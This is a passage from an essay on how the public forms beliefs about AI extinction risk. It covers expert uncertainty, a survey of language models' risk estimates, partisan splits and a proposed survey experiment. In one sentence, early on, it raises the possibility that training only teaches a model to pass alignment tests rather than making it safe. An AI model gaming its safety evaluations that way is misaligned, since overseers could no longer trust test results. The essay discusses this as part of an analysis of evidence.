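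Judging whether an AI system is dangerous is also much less settled than reading an X-ray. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to pass the tests. Cotra thinks that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement, and that much currently depends on it. Trusting a careful expert is still better than trusting a rumour, but the listener should allow for a wide margin of error.

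Agreement among sources can mislead too. Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human researchers gave. Since developers train their models on much of the same text, their agreement probably reflects what people have written about AI risk more than 241 separate assessments of it.

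Deference to the field as a whole also can't explain the most extreme opinions. Someone who adopted the median view of AI researchers would put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 5%. Before Nate Soares's Harvard talk, the audience's median estimate was about ten times as high. Those people may have had good reasons of their own, or trusted a few unusually worried experts.

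A shared response to the experts also wouldn't explain why concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. Two people can hear the same warning and reasonably draw different conclusions if they have different grounds for trusting the speaker. But a speaker's party is a poor guide to whether he understands language models, and people who choose their experts by party will form beliefs that depend less on the evidence.

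A survey experiment could measure how much of the public's concern comes from deferring to evidence. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups, telling one about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, another about METR's judgement that the risk from current models is low, and the third about neither. They would then ask everyone how worried they are about current systems and, separately, about future ones. If people defer to evidence, the first group should be more worried than the third, and the second group should be less worried than the third about current systems. If only the alarming information had an effect, contagion would be the better explanation.
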